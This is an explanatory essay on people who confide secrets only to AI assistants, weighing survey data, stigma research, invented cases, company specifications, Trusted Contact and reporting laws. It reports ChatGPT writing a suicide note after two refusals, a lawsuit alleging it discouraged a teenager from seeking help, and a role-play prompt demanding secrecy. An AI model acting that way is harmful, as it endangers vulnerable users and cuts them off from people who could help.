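# When an AI Assistant Is the Only One a User Tells

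## Who tells a secret only to an AI, and why

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mostly for research, work and practical advice. Some also tell them things they have told nobody else, such as that they drink, are gay, think about suicide or have a partner who hits them. They often choose an assistant because it is not a person and they expect that no relative, colleague or doctor will find out.

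This is awkward for the people who design assistants, because the usual advice to someone in trouble is to talk to a friend or a professional, and these users came to the assistant to avoid doing that. The assistant could steer them towards people anyway, keep the confidence and help with the problem on their own terms, or help them prepare to tell somebody at a time and in words they choose. The right choice depends a good deal on how secrecy affects people and how others react when they hear the secret, but also on who these users are and what they are avoiding.

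The users considered here are keeping something from other people and chose to tell an AI for that reason. Most personal use of AI is different. Someone who wants help with a difficult email, or who chats at three in the morning because her friends are asleep, may be willing to tell a friend the same things. A rough test is to imagine the assistant asking, "Have you talked to anyone about this?" A user with a secret would feel urged to do what they were trying to avoid, while the woman whose friends are asleep would lose nothing by the suggestion.

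### How common it is

The most useful figures come from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults conducted that May. YouGov first screened internet users and found that 27% had used an AI system in the past six months for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes. Of the thousand who then answered a long questionnaire, 39% said yes when asked whether they ever confide things to AI that they would keep from other people. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly one in ten American adults who use the internet confide in AI this way (0.27 × 0.39 = 0.105). Allowing for the margin of error on the 39%, the range is about 9.5% to 11.5%.

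The figure is less precise than the arithmetic suggests, because the seven purposes include amusement and role-play as well as loneliness and personal advice, so the 27% is a much wider group than people who look for comfort. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 about emotional support alone. Only one in ten said they used chatbots for it, rising to one in five among adults under 30. About as many people tell an AI secrets as use one for emotional support. This is plausible because many secrets come out in the middle of a practical question. A man who asks how to treat a sexually transmitted infection may have told nobody else that he has one, even though he is not looking for emotional support.

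The closest check on Elon's figure is a separate survey by YouGov, which found that 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, had confided in a chatbot about a problem or secret they had not told anyone else. YouGov's result is slightly higher than Elon's, even though YouGov used a stricter wording that covered what people had done rather than what they would do. The two figures are not fully independent, because YouGov also recruited Elon's respondents.

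Some surveys report higher figures, but they mostly measure something weaker than telling a secret only to an AI. In DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people*, a June 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. A person who tells her sister about a lump but not her boss would seem to qualify. DuckDuckGo also sells privacy products, including a private AI chat service, so it has an interest in showing that people overshare with its competitors. Verasight's *A third have told an AI something they haven't told the people* also found 32%, for the 30 days before a September 2025 survey. It had 353 respondents and a margin of error of 6.8 points, and its question was about "people close to you", which leaves out doctors and therapists. The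 sensible estimate for secrets kept from everyone else is still one in ten adults, perhaps a little more.

Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, broke down the answers to the Elon question. Answers hardly differed between men and women, or between people with and without a degree. Among those aged 18 to 44, 45% said yes, against 28% of those older. Among the least sociable respondents, 47% told AI things they would not tell people, against 32% of the most sociable. The widest gap was between heavy users of AI, at 53%, and light users, at 14%. These figures don't establish what causes the differences. Isolated people may have fewer others to tell, people with secrets may become heavy users, and anyone who talks to a chatbot every day has more occasions to disclose something. All these surveys cover only adults, so they provide no figure for teenagers.

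### What people tell it

Elon University invited those who said yes to describe what they had in mind, and published a selection of the answers. Many concern grave matters, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, spousal abuse, sexual abuse, addiction, miscarriages and the death of a son. Several respondents write about being bisexual or about their gender. Others mention embarrassing illnesses, cheating, debts, scams they fell for, or things they did and are not proud of.

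Many of the other secrets are trivial. One person sings to the AI and would never sing to anyone else. Another asks for recipes for dishes they pretend to be good at making, and a third wanted to hide from a landlord that wipes had gone down the toilet. The one-in-ten estimate counts trivial and serious secrets alike, so it is an upper limit on the share of people with a serious secret. The answers also show that not every respondent took "other people" to include everyone. One vents suicidal thoughts to AI and would not do this with any person except a therapist. That respondent has a professional to tell, and so is in a very different position from someone who has nobody.

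A good number refused to answer. "If I don't discuss it with other people, then why would I tell you?" wrote one. Another had told an AI about some childhood acts but would not repeat them in the survey because people were going to read it. Because of such refusals, the published answers probably under-represent the most closely guarded secrets. Only 31% of respondents in the Elon University survey had "complete" or "a lot" of trust that their conversations with AI were private, and DuckDuckGo found that just a quarter of its sample knew that the authorities could subpoena AI chats. Many people therefore confide in AI while doubting that it is private. Together with the refusals, this suggests that they want nobody to react to them now and nobody they know to find out.

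### Stigma, and other reasons for silence

Many of these secrets involve what psychologists call a concealable stigma: a trait, condition or history that others would judge but cannot see unless told. Examples include bisexuality, a psychiatric diagnosis and a drinking problem. A concealable stigma comes with both anticipated stigma and self-stigma. Anticipated stigma is the expectation that others will judge, reject or devalue you if they find out. One Elon respondent, for example, tells AI about past wrongs because people might not understand and would be judgmental. Self-stigma is the shame of applying the public's negative view to oneself, as when a parent in the same survey confides things of which he or she is "deeply ashamed". A private chat has no audience, so it relieves anticipated stigma while it lasts, but it does not necessarily reduce self-stigma.

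Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure is not destigmatization* that people who tell machines more of what they have kept hidden do not necessarily feel less stigma. A person can easily tell a chatbot about their depression and still hide it from family, employer and doctor, expecting the same contempt as before. Chen and colleagues call this stigma buffering, meaning that the tool lowers a person's exposure to judgment without changing anyone's attitudes. Researchers have built other chatbots to reduce stigma by educating users or letting them get to know a character with a mental illness. Some of these did reduce blame and the wish to keep one's distance, but ordinary confiding in an assistant involves neither method.

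Chen and colleagues reviewed existing studies and collected no new data, so they argue only that evidence for reduced stigma is missing. Telling a machine might still make it easier to tell a person later; the studies they discuss mostly measured willingness to talk to the AI at a single point in time. They also note that language models have themselves produced stigmatising statements about people with substance use disorders and borderline personality disorder, so confiding in an AI can fail to protect someone from stigma.

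Some people stay silent for reasons other than stigma. One person in the Elon survey puts on a fake smile so that friends and family will not worry, and another cries to the AI instead of bothering a husband. This is burden avoidance, keeping distress from others so as not to worry or tire them, and it was the most common reason Varadarajan and colleagues recorded. Others fear what people would do if they knew. A respondent with bipolar II disorder and suicidal thoughts hides them from loved ones to spare them worry, and from a therapist for fear of forced inpatient treatment. Another uses AI to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". A kinder listener would ease the fear of judgment but not the fear of action, because a kind therapist may still send for help.

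Interviews show that some people also confide in an AI because they can control how fast they open up, a reason that surveys tend to miss. Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in Britain who live with mental health conditions and use language models for support. The participants valued this control as well as the lack of judgment. An autistic participant in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, felt safer with the AI because people judge oversharing. Purohit and Heuer's participants mostly thought that AI was inadequate for suicidal crises and trauma, but the Elon answers show other people using it for both.

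### When people believe that no human is watching

The idea that people confide more readily in a machine is much older than ChatGPT. The best-known experiments come from the University of Southern California, where researchers built an animated on-screen interviewer that asked spoken questions about mood and sleep, nodded, and offered short expressions of sympathy. In a 2014 experiment reported in *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. In both groups, without the participants' knowledge, a human operator controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

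People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who thought a human was controlling it (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6), and made less effort to present themselves favourably (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human was actually in control had no effect on either score. One participant in the human condition complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

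The effects were modest and only just statistically significant. The team had also dropped 94 of its 239 recruits, including everyone who did not believe what the experimenters had told them about the interviewer. These particular scores came from questionnaires about how people felt, rather than counts of what they revealed. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, the journal article on the work went further and reported that people spoke more openly and honestly when they believed only a computer was listening.

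Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, then tested the interviewer with soldiers, who have a reason to hide symptoms because an official health form goes into their military record. Members of the Colorado National Guard just back from a year in Afghanistan answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form, on an anonymous version, and aloud to the virtual interviewer. The 24 with usable data reported an average of 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the interviewer, so anonymity alone made little difference. Lucas and colleagues credit the rapport the interviewer built, though its questions were also open-ended and worded differently. A second study, with identical wording and 126 serving and former soldiers, found a smaller gap (1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form)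 that fell just short of statistical significance. The gap was clear only among people with milder symptoms, who reported 0.53 to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. In both studies the anonymous form came before the interview, so people may have told the interviewer more because they had become more comfortable disclosing symptoms by then.

People don't always disclose more to a machine. In *Virtual Agents Versus Clinical Psychologists*, Japanese students disclosed more about sexual matters to a virtual agent but more about their mental symptoms to a human expert, so the difference may depend on the topic. These comparisons are also dated. The interviewers followed fixed lists of questions, and the participants had come to take part in a study, not to share a secret.

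In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and rate a chatbot and a human stranger as possible listeners. People expected the human to be more supportive but, as in earlier work, expected the chatbot to be less judgmental. They also expected the chatbot to be more confidential, though that gap was far smaller (a standardised difference of 0.17, against 0.71 for judgment). Expected support was the belief most strongly associated with choosing one listener over the other, with freedom from judgment a close second. The human was a stranger whom the participant would never meet again, and confiding in a mother or an employer presumably seems riskier.

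### Shame among people who have already had therapy

*Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Ash, an app made by Slingshot AI for emotional support, rated it as more helpful if they mentioned shame, stigma or fear of judgment when writing about therapy. Of the 1,261 users who completed the survey, 395 wrote comments about therapy that two coders could sort by theme, and 74 of those users mentioned at least one of these concerns. The 74 rated Ash's helpfulness 0.45 points higher than the rest did on a five-point scale, after adjustment for age, gender and comfort in discussing mental health.

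The whole effect came from people who had already spoken to a mental health professional. In that group, those who mentioned shame gave Ash an average of 4.46, and those who did not gave it 3.82. Among people who had never seen a professional, both averages were 3.96. Stamatis and colleagues take this to mean that shame can persist after therapy begins, and some of the comments support this. One woman stopped going after she ran into her former brother-in-law on the way out and pictured her secrets getting back to people she knew.

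Only 25 people in the sample were both ashamed and new to therapy, too few to rule out an effect among them. "Shame" may also not mean quite the same thing in the two groups, because those without therapy explained why they had never gone, while those with it shared any thoughts about their experience. Everyone in the sample already used the app, and a high rating is not evidence that anyone got better. People who had trouble finding a therapist logged 64% more sessions and those who had trouble paying for one logged 70% more, while ashamed users logged no more than others. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash, and a third received part of his research funding from it. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the paper by Stamatis and colleagues in November 2026.

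Even with those reservations, the finding undercuts a common assumption, that a person who has a therapist has somewhere to take the secret.

### Four cases

The reasons for secrecy pull in different directions, and general advice tends to hide this. Four invented people make the differences easier to see.

One example is a gay sixteen-year-old boy who lives with his parents. They have said what they would do with a gay son, and he believes them. He has told no one at school because his cousin goes there. He asks an AI assistant whether there is something wrong with him and how other people knew they were gay. His parents may do what they said, and he depends on them for food and a place to live.

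The second is a married man in his forties who drinks every night after his wife has gone to sleep. Nobody has threatened him. He cannot stand the idea of her knowing, and it is worse because he thinks she would probably be kind about it. He tells the assistant how much he drinks and asks whether he can cut down by himself.

The third person is a woman whose partner hits her, reads her messages and asks where she has been. She describes last weekend to an assistant and asks whether it counts as abuse. She would not mind a sympathetic stranger knowing, but she would be in danger if her partner found out she had told anyone, and he could find the conversation on her phone.

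The fourth is a patient who tells a therapist every Thursday that things are going better, but who thinks about suicide on most days. The patient fears that the therapist would have to act on this, and so tells only an assistant, as Sophie Rottenberg did before her death. Unlike the other three, this patient already has a trained person to talk to for an hour a week, but hides the most important problem from them.

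## The case for steering the user towards other people

If the patient who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist stops writing to the assistant one day, the assistant will not notice and cannot visit to check on them. A sister who knew about the thoughts would probably phone by that evening, and if nobody answered, she would drive over.

The main reason to steer users towards other people is that help with a serious secret is often physical and may go on for months. Somebody might stay the night, come along to an appointment, or notice that the user has stopped eating. This help also depends on somebody feeling responsible for the user. An assistant can offer a decent conversation at any hour, but if it is the only one the user has told, nobody is looking out for them after the conversation ends.

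The argument applies even if the assistant listens well. Good listening might make things worse, because a user who feels better after talking has less reason to tell anybody who could act.

### Sophie Rottenberg

People most often have in mind the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with the chatbot, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with NPR.

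Rottenberg had left her job in Washington in 2024 and spent the summer travelling. That autumn she complained of anxiety, bad sleep and physical symptoms, and by Thanksgiving she was calling it depression. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has suffered from it himself. Her parents helped her find a therapist and put her in touch with doctors. They did not know that she was also talking to ChatGPT about all this until her best friend looked through her laptop, about six months after her death.

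Much of the log consists of ordinary requests for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. But she had also copied a prompt from Reddit that made ChatGPT play a therapist called Harry. According to Reiley in RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*, the prompt gave Harry a thousand years of knowledge about human behaviour and instructed it above all not to betray her confidence.

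Before Thanksgiving, Sophie told Harry that she planned to end her life after the holiday, but did not want to because of what it would do to her family. Sy, Fecteau and Bloom quote the reply in *The complications and risks of relationships with AI chatbots*: "Sophie, I urge you to reach out to someone right now if you can." In another exchange, she wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which advised her to talk to a therapist, consider medication, and write a safety plan listing her triggers, what helped, and whom she could call. It also included 988, the American suicide and crisis line. It is unclear whether she ever contacted the line.

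Sophie did not tell her therapist or her best friend, but her parents knew a little. Reiley told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, that Sophie phoned on 14 December 2024 and said she had considered taking her own life. Her parents drove to fetch her. She then persuaded them that it had been a freakish moment and that she was better, and she died just over seven weeks later. ChatGPT had twice refused to write a suicide note to her parents, but wrote it when she asked a third time.

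*She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter Sophie's death, but argues that it gave Sophie another outlet for her distress. Without it, she thinks, there would have been more "spillover into her relationships with real people", and Sophie might be alive. Her claim is that the AI replaced human contact that would otherwise have happened. She told Hepburn that Sophie used the chatbot as a release valve so that she could keep her secret. She also told Sy and colleagues that it worked almost like an Instagram filter, making Sophie seem more put together than she was.

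Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity and struggled with suicidal thoughts herself as a young adult, read the log for NPR and made a different complaint. She thought ChatGPT had answered Sophie's requests but missed her state of mind, including the shame Whiteside saw in the log. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had started that day and what had happened just before. Her main complaint was that ChatGPT never asked Sophie why she didn't want to talk to her therapist or anybody else. Advice to talk to a therapist does little for somebody who already sees one but leaves out the most important thing.

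Reiley and Whiteside both wanted ChatGPT to bring other people in, but in different ways. Reiley compares it with a human therapist, who she thinks would have had to press for inpatient care or alert the authorities on hearing of a plan with a date. Whiteside would have started by finding out the reason for the silence. That difference matters a great deal to a user who keeps quiet for fear of being sent to hospital. Reiley sees this problem too. She told Hepburn that many people use AI because it can't "rat them out", and that she did not know the answer.

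### How much the case can bear

Nobody can know what Sophie Rottenberg would have done that winter without ChatGPT. She might have told her best friend about her distress, or she might equally have told nobody, given how well she hid it from a therapist she was seeing in person and how quickly she reassured her parents in December.

The phone call in December complicates both sides of the argument. Her parents set out to fetch her as soon as they heard, which no chatbot could have done. But some of her distress did reach them while she was using ChatGPT, and two attentive parents, one of them an expert on depression, knew about a suicidal crisis and still came away believing it had passed. Telling someone once did not keep her safe, and she would have had to keep telling them.

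Cases like this one are also more likely to become public than cases that end well. A person who confides in a chatbot, takes its advice and rings a friend leaves no log for journalists to read. She was also using a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and the mental health experts Chatterjee interviewed think general chatbots have become much safer since.

The case shows that an assistant can urge a suicidal user to contact someone and give the number of a crisis line without any effect. Reiley suspects that the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. This is plausible, though the short, urgent reply about Thanksgiving was apparently no more effective.

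### Feeling like a burden

Reiley's argument has some support in the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed in 2005 to explain why some people want to die and why only a minority of them make a serious attempt. Joiner argued that the wish to die is strongest when someone is in two painful states at once and sees no hope of either changing. One is perceived burdensomeness, the belief that you are a burden and others would be better off without you. The other is thwarted belongingness, the feeling that you have no relationships in which people care for one another. Joiner held that a serious attempt also requires a person to have lost much of the normal fear of pain and death through repeated painful or frightening experiences.

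Both states have to do with other people, and it is mostly other people who can change them. A son who thinks his depression is ruining his parents' lives can find out that he is wrong only if he lets them see it and watches what they do. Burden avoidance stops him from doing this. Confiding in an assistant burdens nobody, which is a large part of its appeal to him, but for the same reason it can't show him that somebody would willingly take on the burden. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told MPR News that she thinks many Americans feel unable to turn to each other because they see themselves as a burden, just as a free and non-judging technology has become available around the clock.

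Sophie Rottenberg fits this picture only partly. Her mother believes that Sophie imagined everyone around her was disappointed in her, and that she was wrong about all of them. Her parents might have talked her out of that belief if they had heard it. But Sophie told Harry that she had a loving family and very good friends, and she said she didn't want to die because it would destroy her family. That is close to the opposite of thinking they would be better off without her. A supporter of steering could reply that she may still have felt alone, because love is not much comfort to someone who suspects it would vanish if others knew the truth.

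A larger difficulty is that Joiner's theory is about what makes people want to die, and it does not follow that telling somebody will help. If a father answers his son's confession with anger or contempt, he strengthens both beliefs he might have dispelled. The theory supports telling people who will respond well, but an assistant usually knows very little about who those people are.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

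The two companies publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and both lean towards steering, though neither goes very far.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a rule, "Respect real-world ties", under which the assistant should support the user's connection to the wider world and may not form any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human company. This is a root rule, which neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch off. In one worked example, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends because they never understand. OpenAI approves of a reply that sympathises, warns that cutting everyone off may be lonelier in the end, and asks whether the user has considered telling the friends how they feel or talking to someone else they trust. It disapproves of a reply that agrees that people let you down and invites the user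 to rely on the assistant.

A lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of something like the second reply. 404 Media's *ChatGPT encouraged suicidal teen not to seek help, lawsuit claims* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from talking to adults about what he was going through. If the allegation is true, this was far worse than failing to steer him towards them.

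OpenAI's rule mainly restrains the assistant from coming between users and other people, and does not require it to send them to anyone. In another example, a user feels lonely tonight, and the approved reply offers to talk without mentioning anyone else. None of the four examples under the rule involves a secret. "Have you thought about telling them how you feel?" is reasonable advice about friends who don't understand, but it could be disastrous if "them" means parents who have made threats about what they would do if their son were gay. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI forbids the model to steer users to serve its own agenda, so a model that kept pressing people to confess would break that rule.

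OpenAI wants its model to steer teenagers more firmly. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the model to encouraging offline relationships and "trusted resources" for users aged 13 to 17, and to taking extra care when they ask it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Being gay is not unsafe behaviour, so the sixteen-year-old's secret should not call for that extra care. But the commitment to encourage offline support still applies to him, and it matters a lot whether the model assumes that the people he can trust are his parents.

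Anthropic gives its model more latitude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. They write that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They also give "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that could backfire. A model trained to follow this rule even when it does the person no good may come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about the user, which could affect how it behaves in quite different situations.

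A user who just wants to vent can also ask Claude not to recommend therapy, and Claude should comply as long as there are no signs of risk. If someone's life is in danger, Claude must refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deploys it has instructed otherwise.

The married man who drinks shows how hard this is to apply. He is an adult who has made a decision about his own life, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect such decisions even while it voices concern. If he asks it to stop bringing up his wife, it probably should. But he has also asked whether he can cut down by himself, and people who drink heavily every day can become dangerously ill if they stop suddenly. The assistant has to tell him to speak to a doctor first, even if he has said he doesn't want to hear about professionals. The reason is medical and would apply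 even if he had no secret.

The products do not always match the intentions set out in these documents. Hepburn tried suicidal language on four chatbots. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT's text mode consistently gave crisis resources. ChatGPT's voice mode gave none until she asked whether it should, and then it gave the crisis line's old number. When she tried again in March 2026, ChatGPT displayed a box with links for calling, texting or chatting with the line. This was one journalist's informal check, but it suggests that whether users get a referral can depend on whether they type or speak. Since late 2025, OpenAI has also treated emotional reliance as a separate safety issue, and it committed in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* to adding it to the standard tests for future models.

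### What the law requires

Legislators have so far mainly required referrals. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. New York has had a similar requirement since November 2025. Both states define companion chatbots partly by their ability to sustain a relationship with the user, so it is debatable how far the laws cover general assistants.

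These laws require little. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the number of a crisis line before either took effect. A company could comply with the duty to refer and still have its chatbot hold the kind of conversation Whiteside criticised, because neither state requires a chatbot to ask why the user has told nobody. The protocols also cover only suicide and self-harm, so they would not help the woman whose partner hits her.

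### Trusted Contact

A referral leaves the next step to the user. Escalation is a move from conversation to outside intervention, such as alerting a contact or emergency services. In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature that can escalate without waiting for the user to act.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. From then on, OpenAI's automated systems check for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first, and suggests ways to start the conversation.

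A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It tells them the user "may be going through a difficult time" and asks them to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The contact can open further details and learn that the user discussed suicide, but OpenAI does not send the conversation. The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

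Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, called this a small step in the right direction. She pointed out to MPR News that the feature is optional and that a user can get round it by opening another account with no contact attached. The invitation can also do harm, because if the chosen friend doesn't accept, the user has one more strained relationship to worry about. Wilcox thinks the design puts the responsibility back on the user. She would prefer companies to work with 988 so that a trained counsellor could join the conversation when someone starts talking about suicide. This handoff would connect the user directly to a human instead of naming a service.

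OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people have enrolled, let alone whether enrolling has helped them.

Someone who confides only in an AI to keep a secret, like the patient who tells the therapist that things are going better, seems unlikely to sign up for a feature that can alert a friend. Inviting the friend would already reveal that the user thinks an alert might one day be necessary. An alert would then reveal exactly what the user was hiding, after strangers at OpenAI had reviewed it.

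Trusted Contact is more likely to help people who enrol before they have anything to hide. By her mother's account, Sophie Rottenberg was unusually well balanced until the autumn of 2024. Had Trusted Contact existed, she might have named her best friend while she was still asking ChatGPT for recipes, as casually as people fill in an emergency contact at a gym. Her message about Thanksgiving, which contained a plan and a date, is the kind that ought to prompt a review. ChatGPT would have warned her first, and she could have removed her friend or moved to another account. I doubt anyone can say whether she would have. But she had written that she really did not want to go through with it, and an ambivalent person may leave in place an arrangement that she would never have set up that week.

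The feature does little for the other three cases. It concerns self-harm, so the husband's drinking and the woman's account of last weekend would not normally trigger it. If she did enrol, her partner might insist on being the contact. The sixteen-year-old is too young for it. If he has a teen account linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert his parents, the people he is afraid of, to signs of acute distress.

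### Declining to be the confidant

Reiley's argument about spillover, if it is right, supports a stricter policy than any the companies have adopted. If the problem is that the assistant serves as an outlet, recommending other people does not help much when the assistant then carries on listening. ChatGPT recommended other people to Sophie Rottenberg, and she kept coming back to ChatGPT. Under the stricter policy, a general assistant would decline the role of confidant altogether, tell the user that this is something for a person to hear, and hand them over to one.

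One reason to want a strict rule is that companies may not otherwise try very hard to steer users towards other people. Wright told MPR News that the business model behind general chatbots is to keep people engaged for as long as possible. A user who confides in a sister instead spends less time with the product. Askell and colleagues say they do not want Claude to be engaging in this way, but outsiders could check a firm rule more easily than a good intention.

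Assistants can already work like this in narrow settings. Askell and colleagues think Claude should simply follow a business's instruction "Don't discuss emotionally difficult topics with people, even if requested." Claude would still tell users what it can't help with, so that they could look elsewhere. This seems fine for an airline's customer service bot, because hardly anyone goes there to confide. But people talk to a general assistant about all kinds of things, and confide in it along the way. Rottenberg's conversations drifted from recipes to fitness and then, in her mother's words, to "what's wrong with me?", with no obvious moment at which to stop her.

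By the time an assistant recognises a secret, the user has already told it. If someone with a concealable stigma types out what they have never told anyone and the assistant tells them to take it elsewhere, they get the rejection they expected from people. The woman whose partner hits her asked a factual question, whether last weekend counted as abuse. An assistant that declined to answer until she spoke to a human would be withholding an answer she needs to decide whether to speak to one.

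Handoffs would also require many more crisis line counsellors, even if most users refused them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in any given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week worldwide, using one company's product. The need for more counsellors is at least as much an argument for funding them as an argument against handoffs, and it applies to Wilcox's proposal as well as to the strict rule.

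The most serious objection is that the user may tell no one. The strict rule works only if users tell a person what the assistant declines to hear, and Reiley's argument rests on the same assumption. Some people would surely give in and call a friend, but others would close the window or try a companion app with weaker safeguards. A patient who fears forced hospital treatment would still have that fear after losing the assistant as a listener. The size of each group matters most here, and we can't estimate it from one death.

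Wilcox's version avoids part of this problem, because the counsellor joins the existing conversation and the user does not have to start again with a stranger on the telephone. The user could still leave as soon as a human appeared. Their decision would depend largely on whether they had agreed to this beforehand and what they believed the counsellor might do next.

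## The case for keeping the user's confidence

Someone who fears being hospitalized against their will judges any listener by what that listener might do next. People who want assistants to keep confidences start from this fear. They want the assistant to listen, answer the question fully, mention what help exists, and let the user decide whether anyone else should know. It could ask once whether the user would like to tell somebody, but it would not keep asking, make its help depend on the answer, or alert anyone.

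The assistant can still speak plainly. When the woman asks whether last weekend counts as abuse, it should tell her that it does and that there are hotlines for people in her position, but it wouldn't push her to call one.

### What users know about their own homes

The sixteen-year-old heard his parents' threat and their tone, while the assistant has only the few sentences he typed. If it encourages him to tell them and is wrong, he may lose his home, and he can't take the disclosure back. If he waits and they would have been kind, he loses months or years of their support, but he can still tell them later. The woman likewise knows when her partner checks her phone and what set him off last time.

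Users are less reliable when they predict how other people will feel. The patient who hides suicidal thoughts may be badly wrong about this, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes Sophie was. Someone who has lived with violence for years may also underestimate it. The assistant can question a prediction without overruling the user, for example by asking what the therapist has said about hospital. The married man who drinks expects his wife to be kind, so his knowledge of his own home is a reason to tell her.

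### Who gets to decide

A user who hasn't told his wife about his drinking can also argue that a competent adult may decide who hears about his health. He could refuse treatment altogether, so it would be odd if he had to justify his silence to an assistant.

A user's right to secrecy ends where the secret endangers someone else. Suppose he mentions that he drives his children to school while still drunk from the night before. The assistant should tell him to stop driving them immediately, but it need not insist that he tell his wife if another arrangement keeps the children out of the car.

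The argument from competence is weaker for minors, but how much weaker depends on the secret. Parents make many decisions for a sixteen-year-old, but they have no say in whether he is gay, and his silence about it harms nobody else. If an adult were abusing him, his wish for secrecy should count for much less, because children often can't judge the danger they are in or see a way to end it.

The argument is also weaker in a suicidal crisis, when a person may want something they would reject a few hours later. Adults can partly address this problem by choosing in advance who should be told, as Trusted Contact allows.

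### How the fear of a report affects people

People who expect a listener to report what they say may say less, or nothing. The best evidence comes from mandatory reporting laws, which require certain people, such as doctors and teachers, to tell the authorities about suspected abuse whether or not the victim agrees. Many American states apply such laws to injuries from partner violence. In 18 states, by a 2016 count, every adult had to report suspected child abuse, and most states treat a child's exposure to violence between adults as a form of harm.

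*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analysed a short questionnaire that 2,462 adults filled in while waiting for an advocate on the chat service of America's National Domestic Violence Hotline in spring 2015. Of these adults, 35% had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report what they said. When asked whom they had avoided, 29% named a relative or friend, 27.5% named a medical or mental health worker, and 19% said they had turned to nobody. Many feared that their partner would go to jail and come back angrier, or that they would lose their children.

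Fifteen per cent of the survey's respondents had tried to get help and been warned that the listener would have to report what they shared. Of the 341 people who had heard this warning, 61% changed what they said. Among those who explained how, a third said they left things out or misrepresented them, and 23% had stopped seeking help from that person or from anyone. Only 2.5% told everything to trigger a report. About 8% of the whole sample had been through a report. Just over half of them said it made their situation much worse, and 2% said it made their situation much better.

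These last figures probably make reporting look worse than it is. People whose partners stopped hitting them after a report had less reason to contact a hotline in 2015. Lippy and colleagues also had no comparison group in places without such laws, and some respondents may have avoided friends who had no duty to report. The finding about warnings is more useful here because it describes what people did when they learned that a listener might act. Earlier research was more mixed. Jordan and Pritchard found in 2018 that few survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, although nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report them.

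Teenagers seem to react in much the same way. *It Would've Been So Beautiful* (Shaw, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) analysed interviews with 21 people in one north-eastern state who had been sexually assaulted between the ages of 12 and 17. Sixteen had not sought formal help, and mandatory reporting was a reason for all of them, though a secondary one for seven. They feared police involvement, their parents finding out, and losing control over what happened next. One had nearly told a school social worker she liked. "I wanted to be able to tell someone and then have the choice," she said, adding that she would probably have chosen the police or the hospital anyway. The sample was small, and some participants were recalling events from decades earlier.

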